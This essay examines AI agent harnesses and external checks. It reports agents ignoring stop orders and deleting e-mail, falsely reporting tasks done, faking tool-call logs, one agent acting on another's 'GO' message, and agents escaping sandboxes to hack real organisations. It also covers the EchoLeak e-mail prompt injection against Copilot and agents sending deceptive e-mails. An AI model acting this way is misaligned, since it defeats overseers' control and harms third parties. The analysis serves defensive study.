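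The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls disclosure "dangerously lagging". The counts support the claim that disclosure is lagging, but they can't establish that the lag is dangerous, because a well-tested agent whose vendor publishes nothing gets the same empty entries as an untested one. A buyer who relies on published documents can't tell the two apart either.

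### Seven weeks of Claude Code

Claude Code was the only agent in the Index with information on all eight safety items. Even so, for much of the following spring, its users could not find out why it had got worse.

Users began complaining about the quality of Claude Code in early March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three unrelated changes.

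| Change to the harness | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Old reasoning deleted on every turn instead of once | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The first change was deliberate. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. Anthropic explained the new default in a message inside the product. Users could change it back, but most didn't. Anthropic restored the old default after more complaints.

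The second was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that the model has a record of why it made earlier edits. Anthropic meant the harness to delete old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after an hour's break, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the harness deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept editing files and calling tools with less and less record of its reasons. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Some also ran out of their usage allowance sooner, which Anthropic attributes to the same bug.

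The third change added a line to the system prompt, the vendor's standing instruction to the model, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two of its models.

Willison (2026) stresses that all three faults were in the harness, not the models. The faults affected companies that had built on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for making agents, but not companies that had built their own harness around the same models, because Anthropic's API was unaffected. Customers of the companies using the SDK might have seen the effects without knowing that Anthropic was involved.

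Users noticed the problems before Anthropic could confirm them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the symptoms varied with when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on. Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and at first neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic's staff could read all the code, but they still took more than a week to find the cause.

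LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises Anthropic for silently degrading the product for seven weeks while users assumed they were at fault. This criticism is unfair for the first change, which Anthropic had announced, but fairer for the second, because nobody outside the company could have worked out from the agent's forgetfulness that the harness was deleting its reasoning.

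A customer would have struggled to catch these changes with its own tests, because a 3% drop is very hard to detect. If an agent passes 80% of its test tasks, a customer would need nearly 3,000 tasks before the change and another 3,000 after it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall to 77% at the usual 5% significance level. Repeating the same tasks reduces the number needed, but a firm with fifty tasks would still notice only a large drop. Fixed rules are much easier to test. If the agent must never refund 400 euros, a single such refund shows that the rule has failed.

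Anthropic has promised to test every system prompt change on each model, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version. It has also promised to explain product decisions on X and GitHub, which customers can see most easily. None of the three changes loosened a permission rule, but those rules are part of the same software and change through the same updates.

### An e-mail to Copilot

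The second case is a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. In January 2025 the firm Aim Security found that an outsider could extract a company's internal data by sending an employee an e-mail. The employee didn't have to click anything, because the attack worked when Copilot processed the e-mail while helping the employee with something else. The flaw became known as EchoLeak. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, it received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

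Copilot had defences against this kind of attack. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper analysing the flaw, lists a classifier that looks for injected instructions, a filter that removes some external links from answers, and browser settings that restrict which sites Copilot's page may load content from. Copilot counted as harnessed under Hammant's test because software outside the model could block an answer before it did any damage. The attack still worked, even though Microsoft could truthfully have told a customer that Copilot screened for prompt injection.

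Microsoft took nearly five months to repair the flaw. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft had a fix ready by April but delayed it after its engineers found further vulnerabilities in May. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, said the delay was on the "very high side" for such a flaw. Microsoft then applied the repair on its own servers and published an advisory. SecurityWeek reported that customers didn't have to do anything.

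Customers couldn't have done much earlier, either, because an outside firm found the flaw and only Microsoft could change the filters. For those five months, they had no public warning to help them decide what Copilot should be allowed to read. Microsoft had a good reason for the silence, since a warning would also have told attackers where to look. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw. That may well be true, but a customer could check it only with its own records of what Copilot had retrieved and where the data had gone.

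### Would the shop do better alone?

A small retailer would probably not be better off building its own harness, which would be unlikely to have an injection classifier or a security firm looking for holes in it. Liu estimates that building a competent harness costs about as much as running the model, and organisations without experienced software engineers are the least able to spend that money well. When a vendor runs the software, one repair also protects every customer, whereas if each customer ran its own copy, some would still be running the vulnerable version months later.

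Having many users also makes faults easier to find. Anthropic says it found the Claude Code faults because people sent reports and reproducible examples. An agent with one customer wouldn't have attracted enough complaints to show a pattern.

In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) cautiously report an OpenAI result that favours vendors' harnesses. After its models broke out of isolation during internal security tests in July 2026 and compromised other organisations' systems, OpenAI built an evaluation of that behaviour. In preliminary experiments, replacing its research set-up with the harness and system prompt from its products could reduce the models' measured tendency to attack systems outside the task more than 100-fold. However, OpenAI was testing its own product on a single evaluation, and the research set-up lacked the product's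 safeguards. A competent customer's own harness would presumably do better than that set-up.

Central control also means that a vendor's mistakes reach many customers at once. The shop still gets more protection by renting, but it can verify less of that protection.

### Who answers for what

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, who develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, who uses it. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Gertler and colleagues point out that Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation of how the components fit together, how the provider tested the system, and which changes it planned in advance. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically.

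That documentation is for regulators. Under Article 13, the deployer receives instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limits, human oversight arrangements, and how to collect and interpret the logs. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and report serious incidents. It must also keep any logs under its control for at least six months. If only the vendor can access the logs, the vendor must keep them.

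Almost none of this would apply to the shop's refund agent, because refunding kettles isn't a high-risk use. High-risk systems are those with certain listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and those that are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of them. If the shop also had the agent rank job applicants, it would become the agent's provider under Article 25, which covers deployers who use a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. The shop would then have to give regulators documentation of a harness it had never seen. The original vendor would have to help unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses beforehand, as a cautious vendor will do in its terms.

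The high-risk duties don't apply yet. Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for the listed uses would otherwise have started on 2 August 2026.

A different duty, in Article 50, does cover the refund agent. Providers must design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms generally leave telling people to their business customers.

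Even where the documentation duties apply, Gertler and colleagues find no common format for reporting a change to the harness when the model stays the same. They find none in the newer laws of Colorado, California or South Korea either.

### Terms, logs and audits

If the law doesn't entitle a deployer to the information, the deployer can try to get it by contract. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) advise organisations to work out where their control ends and where they depend on agreements with others. They wrote about agents that deal with other organisations' agents, but the advice applies equally to a vendor's harness.

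Liu wants buyers to weigh three things alongside performance: whether they can understand what the agent did, whether they can interrupt it and recover safely, and whether they could replace its model or vendor. He argues that a product with slightly better benchmark results may be the worse purchase if it has no readable records and no practical way to switch. He also wants separate approval for the model, the harness configuration and the application, so that nobody approves a harness merely by approving its model. After the Claude Code episode, a buyer might add a contract term requiring notice of changes to hidden prompts and default settings.

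A small organisation has no power to insist on any of this. Gertler and colleagues expect the pressure on vendors to come from large institutional buyers and from leaderboards that refuse to list a product without disclosure.

Exportable logs are probably the easiest concession to obtain, and they would solve the problem of the 30-day deletion. But a log is only as reliable as the software that writes it. An independent investigation of the July 2026 incident at OpenAI found that agents had shared ways of faking tool calls, so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. It found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Gertler and colleagues therefore want the recorder kept out of the agent's reach and its entries checked against independent evidence. The shop already has such evidence for refunds in the payment company's statement, which lists the money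 that left the account.

An independent auditor could read the hidden prompts and code in confidence and report whether the code enforces the 50-euro limit or a prompt only asks the model to follow it, which the shop's tests couldn't establish. Such audits seem to be rare. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for three of the 30 agents they studied. An audit also covers only the version the auditor saw, and Anthropic changed Claude Code's behaviour three times in under seven weeks.

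### A record that travels with the harness

Gertler and colleagues' own proposal addresses that problem. They want every harness to have a specification in a common format, made up of five records:

- what the vendor ships in a release
- which parts may change afterwards, and on whose authority
- the configuration actually present when a run starts
- any significant change during the run
- the configuration and outcome when the run ends

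The format has a separate entry for each part of the harness, including the sandbox and the permission rules. Two products can both advertise a "control layer" but give their agents very different powers, and a single entry for security would hide the difference. The precedent is the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. A US executive order formalised it, and it made software supply chains easier to audit without requiring vendors to publish everything.

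Under this scheme, vendors could keep their prompts private and publish only a *hash* of each file, a short string that changes if the file changes. By comparing hashes, a customer could tell that the vendor had altered a hidden prompt on 16 April without being able to read it. A customer whose agent had got worse that week would then know to complain to the vendor, although the changed hash wouldn't show that the alteration did any harm.

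Vendors don't have to adopt the format. Claude Code, Gertler and colleagues' worked example, doesn't natively produce any of the three run-level records. Gertler and colleagues derived the format from coding agents and call its application to other kinds of agent a hypothesis, so it may not suit a CRM agent. They also concede that a record a system generates about itself can omit things.

The deletion bug shows a related weakness. The specification has an entry for how a harness manages its history, and its authors would like software to fill in such entries from the configuration. On 26 March that entry would have described Anthropic's intended policy, which was to delete old reasoning once after an hour's break. Somebody would still have had to look at what the harness was sending to the model to discover that it was deleting old reasoning on every turn.

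## What happens when nothing external checks the agent?

Suppose the online shop's agent refunds 400 euros for a 40-euro kettle, and the owner finds out from her bank statement. One of three things has probably gone wrong:

- Nobody built a check. The agent had the login to the payment account and no limit.
- The only check was an instruction. The prompt told the model never to refund more than 50 euros, and the model requested 400 anyway.
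- Somebody built a check, but it was misconfigured or it failed. The limit was in the code, but a clerk had typed 500 instead of 50, or the agent reached the account by a route that the limit didn't cover.

The bank statement looks the same in all three cases, but each needs a different repair. In the first, the owner has to build a limit. In the second, she has to move the limit out of the prompt and into code. In the third, she has to test the existing limit and probably add a second one that works independently of it. Press reports often describe all three as an agent going rogue, which doesn't indicate which repair is needed.

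By Hammant's test, the agent is unharnessed in the first two cases. In the third, it counted as harnessed until the money left the account. One incident can involve more than one of these gaps, because an agent may be reliably blocked from some actions but free to take others.

### OpenClaw's defaults

Hammant's example of an unharnessed product is OpenClaw. He has never tried it, because it can reach whatever the machine can reach, so the project's documentation is better evidence of how it works. A program called the Gateway runs on the owner's computer. It holds the settings and passwords, connects a language model to chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and passes on the model's tool calls. Those calls let the agent run shell commands, change files, use the network and send messages to other people.

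According to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), the agent's personality and operating instructions are text files that OpenClaw adds to the prompt on every turn, and the agent can edit them. By default, the Gateway also starts a turn every 30 minutes, whether or not anyone has written to the agent, so that the agent can work through a checklist.

According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing is off by default, and commands run without approval prompts on the machine that hosts the Gateway. The developers intend this for an assistant with one trusted owner and don't regard it as a vulnerability.

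The defaults are stricter about who may message the agent. On most chat services, a stranger who writes to it gets a pairing code, and the agent doesn't process the message until the owner approves the sender. The current edition of OpenClaw's *Security* calls the defaults "conservative", which is a fair description of how they restrict senders. But a stranger can still reach the agent by putting a prompt injection in an e-mail to its owner.

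The developers know this. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Security* called rules in the system prompt "soft guidance" and advised owners to assume that somebody can manipulate the model, and to limit the damage it could then do. That is good advice, but the default settings leave most of these precautions to the owner. A built-in audit command points out risky settings, and she can run commands in a container with no network access, require approvals or remove the shell tool. If she does none of these, her agent is in the first of the three situations, at least for shell commands.

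### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, added her own safeguard to OpenClaw's defaults when she connected it to her e-mail in February 2026. (Liu treats this inbox case as a harness failure.) Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. It started deleting e-mails anyway and continued after she sent orders to stop from her phone. She then ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed the processes.

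Her rule was an instruction to the model, so this was the second situation. The rule had worked for weeks on what she called her toy inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and filled the prompt, so the software summarised the history. By her account, the summary left out her instruction. She had learned little about this risk from the weeks of successful tests, because the small inbox never triggered a summary.

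Her orders to stop were only instructions too. Killing the processes worked, but she had to be standing at the machine to do it.

A read-only login would have been a better check. The agent only needed to read the inbox to suggest deletions, so the login would have let it do the task while protecting every message, whatever happened to the instruction. Afterwards the agent produced an apology and reported that it had saved the approval rule to its memory as a hard rule, which may last longer than a line in a conversation but is still only an instruction.

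The story comes from Yue's posts, and some of it is uncertain. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of e-mails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it attempted to delete them. The lost instruction is Yue's own explanation for the agent's behaviour. She had earlier removed every "be proactive" line she could find from the agent's files, but wrote that she might have missed one.

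### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira and colleagues studied OpenClaw agents more systematically. Four of their six agents ran on the open-weights model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, 20 gigabytes of storage, an e-mail account and access to Discord, a chat service. The agents could use the shell without restriction, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers used the agents for two weeks, and many tried to break them.

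This was the first situation, by design. The virtual machines kept the agents away from anybody's personal files, but nothing outside the model screened the commands an agent ran on its own machine or the e-mails it sent.

The paper presents eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and used up computing resources without limit. They were open to impersonation, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In one case, a conflict over confidentiality ended with an agent disabling its e-mail client because it had no tool for deleting a single e-mail. The agent didn't properly verify that the sensitive information was gone.

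Several agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise, which is a problem for anyone relying on records. In the shop, an agent might report a refund it never made. Having a clerk approve the refund beforehand wouldn't catch this, so someone would also have to check the payment account.

The researchers also describe attacks that failed. One agent refused to help forge the sender of an e-mail, and another resisted an attempt to manipulate it. Even without an outside check, models sometimes refuse harmful requests, but these cases can't show how often.

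The study doesn't report how often the agents failed. It also had no control group of agents running with approvals or a sandboxed shell, so it can't show which failures a harness would have prevented. Shapira and colleagues call the study exploratory and argue that a single counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. That's true, and it was the right method for finding problems that nobody had listed in advance.

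Two details make the agents look less alarming than the paper's title suggests. First, they rarely took the initiative. Even when told to act autonomously, they usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, and their scheduled tasks often failed to start until a person noticed. The researchers think software faults explain part of this. Second, OpenClaw's documentation rules out sharing an agent among people who don't trust one another, and warns that everyone who can message an agent shares its powers. Some of the failures resulted from this kind of sharing. The exclusion is a limited defence, though, because an agent that answers e-mail always deals with people its owner doesn't know.

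### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The incident at OpenAI in July 2026 belongs mainly to the third situation. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent received a flawed program and had to exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden string. Some of the agents instead broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

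According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in a sandbox and was supposed to get software packages from an internal service, so that it wouldn't need the public internet. Network controls blocked other outbound traffic, most agents were meant to work in isolation from one another, and a tool monitored for suspicious activity.

Other protections were missing. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber requests, to measure what the models could do without them. It also wasn't using the production system prompt or the automatic reviewer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do, but hadn't connected them to this test.

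The agents got out through the package service, which had its own internet access. They exploited flaws in the service that its maker didn't know about, and also used it to leave notes for one another. From there they found login credentials that other people had exposed online. They used these and further unknown flaws to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and download four private code repositories.

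ExploitGym may have made this more likely. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Most of the agents had already obtained the flag by cheating, but their chains of thought show them trying to meet a second condition they had read about in a public description of the test. OpenAI's version didn't check that condition, so the extra work couldn't have raised their scores.

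### Alerts that stopped nothing

Signs that the barriers were failing appeared before the breach. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, the monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and its message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run need not be stopped.

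On 4 July the agents' activity disabled the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the escape routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had found another way out. After Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI received a further alert on 19 July and connected the attack to its own agents the next day.

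Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. On 27 June, the responders had a veto and chose not to use it, apparently without understanding what the messages meant. They had investigated before deciding, so their failure differs from the approval fatigue of a programmer clicking through prompts.

OpenAI believes that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is plausible but weak evidence, because OpenAI made it afterwards and had tuned the monitors for the review to catch this sort of behaviour. The June alert also reached the people responsible, and the run continued, so OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts may matter more than better detection. Under that rule, responders should pause the activity unless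 they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The second situation also arose among the agents. One agent noted in its chain of thought that its instructions covered the exercise but not Hugging Face's real systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents left the board, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. The instructions therefore restrained some agents, but at least one went beyond them after a message from an agent it did not know.

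Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent 91-page analysis of the incident, but that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The decision on 27 June falls outside those dates, so the public has only OpenAI's account of it.

### Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

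OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and broke into a real organisation's systems.

These cases also belong to the third situation, but the barrier was misconfigured, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken through theirs. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left internet access on. The agents were supposed to be attacking fictional practice targets, but with internet access the same attacks could hit a real company.

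*Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) adds that the three models involved (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype) each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. A deployer therefore can't count on a model to notice a configuration error and stop.

The third laboratory case had no barrier to break or misconfigure. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, ran a cyber security challenge with AI agents 122 times. In ten runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber classifiers were off.

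Scientific American reports that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't escape from a sandbox. That puts these runs in the first situation. The test had an intended scope, but no network barrier kept the agents inside it. They created false identities on GitHub, tried to persuade software maintainers to cooperate, sent deceptive e-mails and planted prompt injections. One maintainer, who hadn't agreed to take part in the test, acted as a kind of external check by rejecting an agent's code.

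AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. The activity had lasted from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes, so AISI seems to have taken longer to notice it than to end it. The paper states that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm. It also refers to two challenges, whereas AISI's summary mentions one.

### What the numbers can't show

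| Case | Missing or failed check | Was the gap deliberate? | Size of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted inbox | Instruction only | No | One person's inbox |
| *Agents of Chaos* | None on commands or e-mails | Yes | 6 agents, two weeks |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Sandbox failed, other protections absent | Partly | 898 tasks |
| Anthropic | Network barrier misconfigured | No | 141,006 runs |
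| AISI | No barrier to the internet | Yes | 122 runs |

A deployer can't use these cases to estimate how often an agent with no effective check does damage. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. At AISI, ten runs in 122 went out of bounds, or about one in 12. Neither rate applies to a shop, and the second is nearly four thousand times the first.

Anthropic's figure is probably too low even for its own tests. Its denominator includes every run the company reviewed, and PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) describes the review as a search for models that had got online from environments that should have kept them offline. A more useful denominator would include only the runs in which the network was open, which may be a small fraction of the total.

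AISI's rate has the opposite problem. Its agents had an offensive task and an open network, whereas a bookkeeping agent would have little reason to invent a GitHub identity. One of the seven models tested caused most of the trouble, and the 19 actions aren't independent events. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI's researchers attribute them to "a few connected behaviors".

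There are hardly any figures on ordinary use. Nobody counts how many inboxes OpenClaw agents have tidied without incident or how many e-mails they have wrongly deleted. Yue's case became known because she posted about it and her job made it a good story. Even then, the AI Incident Database didn't create its entry until 18 June, almost four months later. Anthropic had transcripts but searched them only after another company's scandal prompted it to, and someone running an agent at home may never find out what it did.

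The number and severity of reported incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often unchecked agents cause harm. The cases do show that a model can't be relied on to keep to a limit it has only been told about, and that a sandbox that held last month can still fail. This is enough to justify a hard limit on the shop's refunds, since one failure could empty its account, but not enough to calculate how much the limit is worth.

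### When "Saved!" is only text

At the far right of Hammant's chart, the model replaces the application instead of operating it. His example is an experimental operating system that had no code for its file editor, browser or spreadsheet, and used a model to behave like each of them on demand. He had lost the link to it and describes no other system of this kind, so we can only judge such applications by how they work, without a record of people using them.

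In an ordinary word processor, the Save button runs code that writes the file and then reports success or an error, and a programmer can read that code. In a generated word processor, the model generates what the user sees after each click. After a click on Save, it may show "Saved!" because that message usually comes next. The file may have been saved in the right place, in the wrong place or not at all. Hammant points out that there is no save routine anyone could read to find out.

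*Agents of Chaos* describes the same problem in a system that people already use, where agents falsely reported that they had finished tasks. Suppose the shop replaced its returns page with a generated one. A customer might fill in the form, see "Refund requested" and wait for weeks, although the shop's database contained no request.

Hammant describes this end of the chart as the absence of an *oracle*, a term he takes from the programmer Sam Ruby for an independent means of judging whether a result is right. This goes too far because, as he says himself, a document saved by a generated word processor is a real file on disk. Any ordinary program can open it and compare it with what the user typed. It's the word processor that lacks an oracle, and it may be a different program the next time the user opens the document.

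Software can compare the file with the text after every save, so the user doesn't have to. The model can request the save through a tool call. Code outside the model then writes the file, reads it back, compares it with the text and, if they match, displays "Saved" in a part of the screen that the model can't change. The message would then report an actual save, as it does in other programs. On the generated returns page, the confirmation could likewise come from the database, with a reference number that exists only if the return request does. Both designs use ordinary code for part of the application, so the model generates less of it, but few users would mind.

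Ordinary code can also check a file's contents, for example by recalculating the totals in a generated spreadsheet. Storage that keeps every earlier version lets a user recover a document after a bad save if she notices the problem in time.

Testing the application in advance is less useful than usual. If the model saves correctly 300 times out of 300, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, since a system that fails one time in a hundred has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This bound also applies only to the same model and prompt, and to saves like those in the test. A comparison after each save doesn't have these limitations.

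Some faults don't show up in any independent record. If a generated editor rewords a sentence without notice while changing the font, comparing the two versions will show the new wording, but only the author knows whether she wanted it. With ordinary software, a programmer could trace the fault to a line of code and correct it for everybody. Hammant writes that in this case there is no code to compare with the intention, and the user just senses that something is wrong.

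Hammant offers a precedent from hardware. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the better ones, to produce a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. The circuit relied on physical quirks of the silicon and often depended on the particular chip. He says telecoms and safety-critical industries never adopted the approach because engineers couldn't fully explain such a circuit or reliably verify how it would behave on another chip or at another temperature.

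## Does tighter constraint cost performance?

Developers disagree about how constraint affects the quality of a system's work. Some think a fixed workflow wastes a capable model's ability to plan, because the developer chooses the steps before seeing the case. A customer whose kettle arrived cracked and whose replacement went to her old address, for example, needs a sequence of steps that the shop's developer probably never wrote.

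Liu takes the opposing view, that constraint makes a model's capability reliable. He argues that a good harness restricts what an agent may do but lets it do more things dependably, and he calls under-specified agents "technically worse agents".

These views are partly about different things. Critics of workflows object to restrictions that take options away from the model. Many of Liu's constraints, such as a saved session history that helps an agent resume interrupted work, don't take any options away. To settle the dispute, an experiment would have to vary the restrictions while keeping the helpful features the same, and few experiments do.

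Agentless, a 2024 system by Xia and colleagues, repaired faults in open-source software by following a fixed sequence of locating the fault, writing patches and testing them. It solved more of a standard set of GitHub issues than the open-source agents of the time. Vendors have since replaced the models used in that comparison, so newer comparisons matter more.

### Workflows and agents on the same tasks

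Kumar, Lei and colleagues made the broadest of these comparisons in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026). Over about six weeks they built systems for 19 tasks, including medical calculations, trip planning and retail customer service. For each task they wrote a workflow in ordinary Python and built an agent that chose its own steps in a reason-and-act loop. Both used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and the same tools. A third version made a single call to the model without tools.

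| Task | Workflow | Agent | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about financial reports | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Applying tax rules | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Working with medical records | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Retail customer service | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Maths problems with tables | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| **Average score, all 19 tasks** | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
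| **Average cost per 100 cases** | $0.70 | $1.66 | $0.44 |

The workflow scored higher on 12 tasks and the agent on seven. The workflow was cheaper on all 19.

Just over half of the total lead in accuracy comes from two tasks, financial reports and tax rules. Without them, the averages are 0.64 and 0.60. On retail customer service, the task most like the shop's, the agent scored slightly higher but cost $7.03 per 100 cases, compared with $4.75 for the workflow.

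The penguin questions are the best evidence that a workflow can waste a model's capability. The model got 93% of them right in a single call and only 63% when the workflow divided the problem into steps. Accuracy also fell, but by less, on questions about geometric shapes.

Kumar and colleagues also put more effort into the workflows than into the agent. They tuned the workflows by hand on practice data, while the agent ran on a default prompt generated from the task description. The agent's tool calls often failed because of errors in form or meaning. Tuning can reduce such errors, and a stronger model would probably make fewer. Kumar and colleagues add that tuning agents is slow and expensive, and that some badly planned agent experiments cost hundreds of dollars. A firm with a small budget might therefore see much the same result, but the study can't show how a well-tuned agent on one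 of the best current models would compare.

Some of the benefit seems to come from having a procedure, even if nothing enforces it. Kumar and colleagues' handwritten single-call prompts scored 0.56 on average, level with the agent. Much of the improvement came from suggested steps, and without them the average was 0.50. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) similarly reports that agents given detailed instructions, which named file paths and formats, passed more checkpoints than agents given vague ones on most of 12 tasks, at about the same cost. In both studies the model could depart from the instructions.

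In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026), agents were much better than a workflow at repairing research code. A prompt-based workflow using Qwen3-Coder repaired 52.9% of the cases with the simplest errors. The same model did 28.6 percentage points better in the agent OpenCode and 43.4 points better in Claude Code. One likely reason is that a program often has to run before its next error appears, so a developer can't list the repairs in advance.

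That fits Anthropic's 2024 guide. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) summarises the guide's advice as saying that developers should use a predefined workflow when they know the subtasks, and an agent when each finding determines what to do next.

Average scores also hide variation between runs. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) compared conventional scripted automation with an autonomous agent on a healthcare portal, where each had to log in, search for patients and download their files. Both completed every step for the patients registered there, and differed mainly in computing cost and running time. But the agent's overall results improved between two rounds on the same patients, and the researchers, who had expected its flexibility to make it more consistent, rated it less predictable than the script. A clinic using the agent could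 not be sure that a third round would go as well as the second.

### When a model writes the workflow

Workflows may waste less of a model's capability when a model writes them instead of a person. Kumar and colleagues also had a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write workflows and revise them based on a record of failed cases. On eight of the tasks, the best combination of machine-written tools and workflows averaged 0.76, compared with 0.55 for the hand-written versions. An agent that used machine-written tools but still chose its own steps averaged 0.54. The agent cost $11.17 per 100 cases, compared with $0.73 for the machine-written workflow.

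In Hammant's terms, this moves the model's planning from run time to build time. The strong model plans once, and people can read the plan before anyone depends on it.

The 0.76 is probably too high, because Kumar and colleagues report the best of five rounds, scored on the same data they used to pick it. On three tasks, the generated programs sometimes didn't use the language model and found answers with text matching and ordinary search. Most of these programs also worked on new cases, but benchmark puzzles have a regular form that customers' e-mails lack.

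*Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a similar approach in production. An organisation let agents explore how to handle recurring problems, then converted proven behaviour into deterministic workflows that needed no model calls. Cost fell by more than 70% while volume doubled. The paper notes that these are observations of one platform over eight months, not a controlled comparison. It also warns that an organisation can turn a pattern into a workflow before it has seen enough cases. To guard against this, people review the final logic, and the platform can return a pattern to the agents. The agents still handle problems that occur only once.

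### Scores under different harnesses

Other experiments keep the agent's freedom roughly constant and change the harness. Ding, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *WildClawBench*, gave agents 60 tasks, such as scheduling meetings from e-mails or sorting a batch of PDFs. A typical run took about eight minutes and more than 20 tool calls. Four models ran in each of four harnesses:

| Model | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes Agent |
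|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.3% | 48.4% | 56.8% | 50.7% |
| GLM 5 | 42.6% | 31.0% | 38.9% | 46.4% |
| MiMo V2 Pro | 40.2% | 29.9% | 35.3% | 48.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 33.8% | 32.0% | 35.8% | 37.1% |

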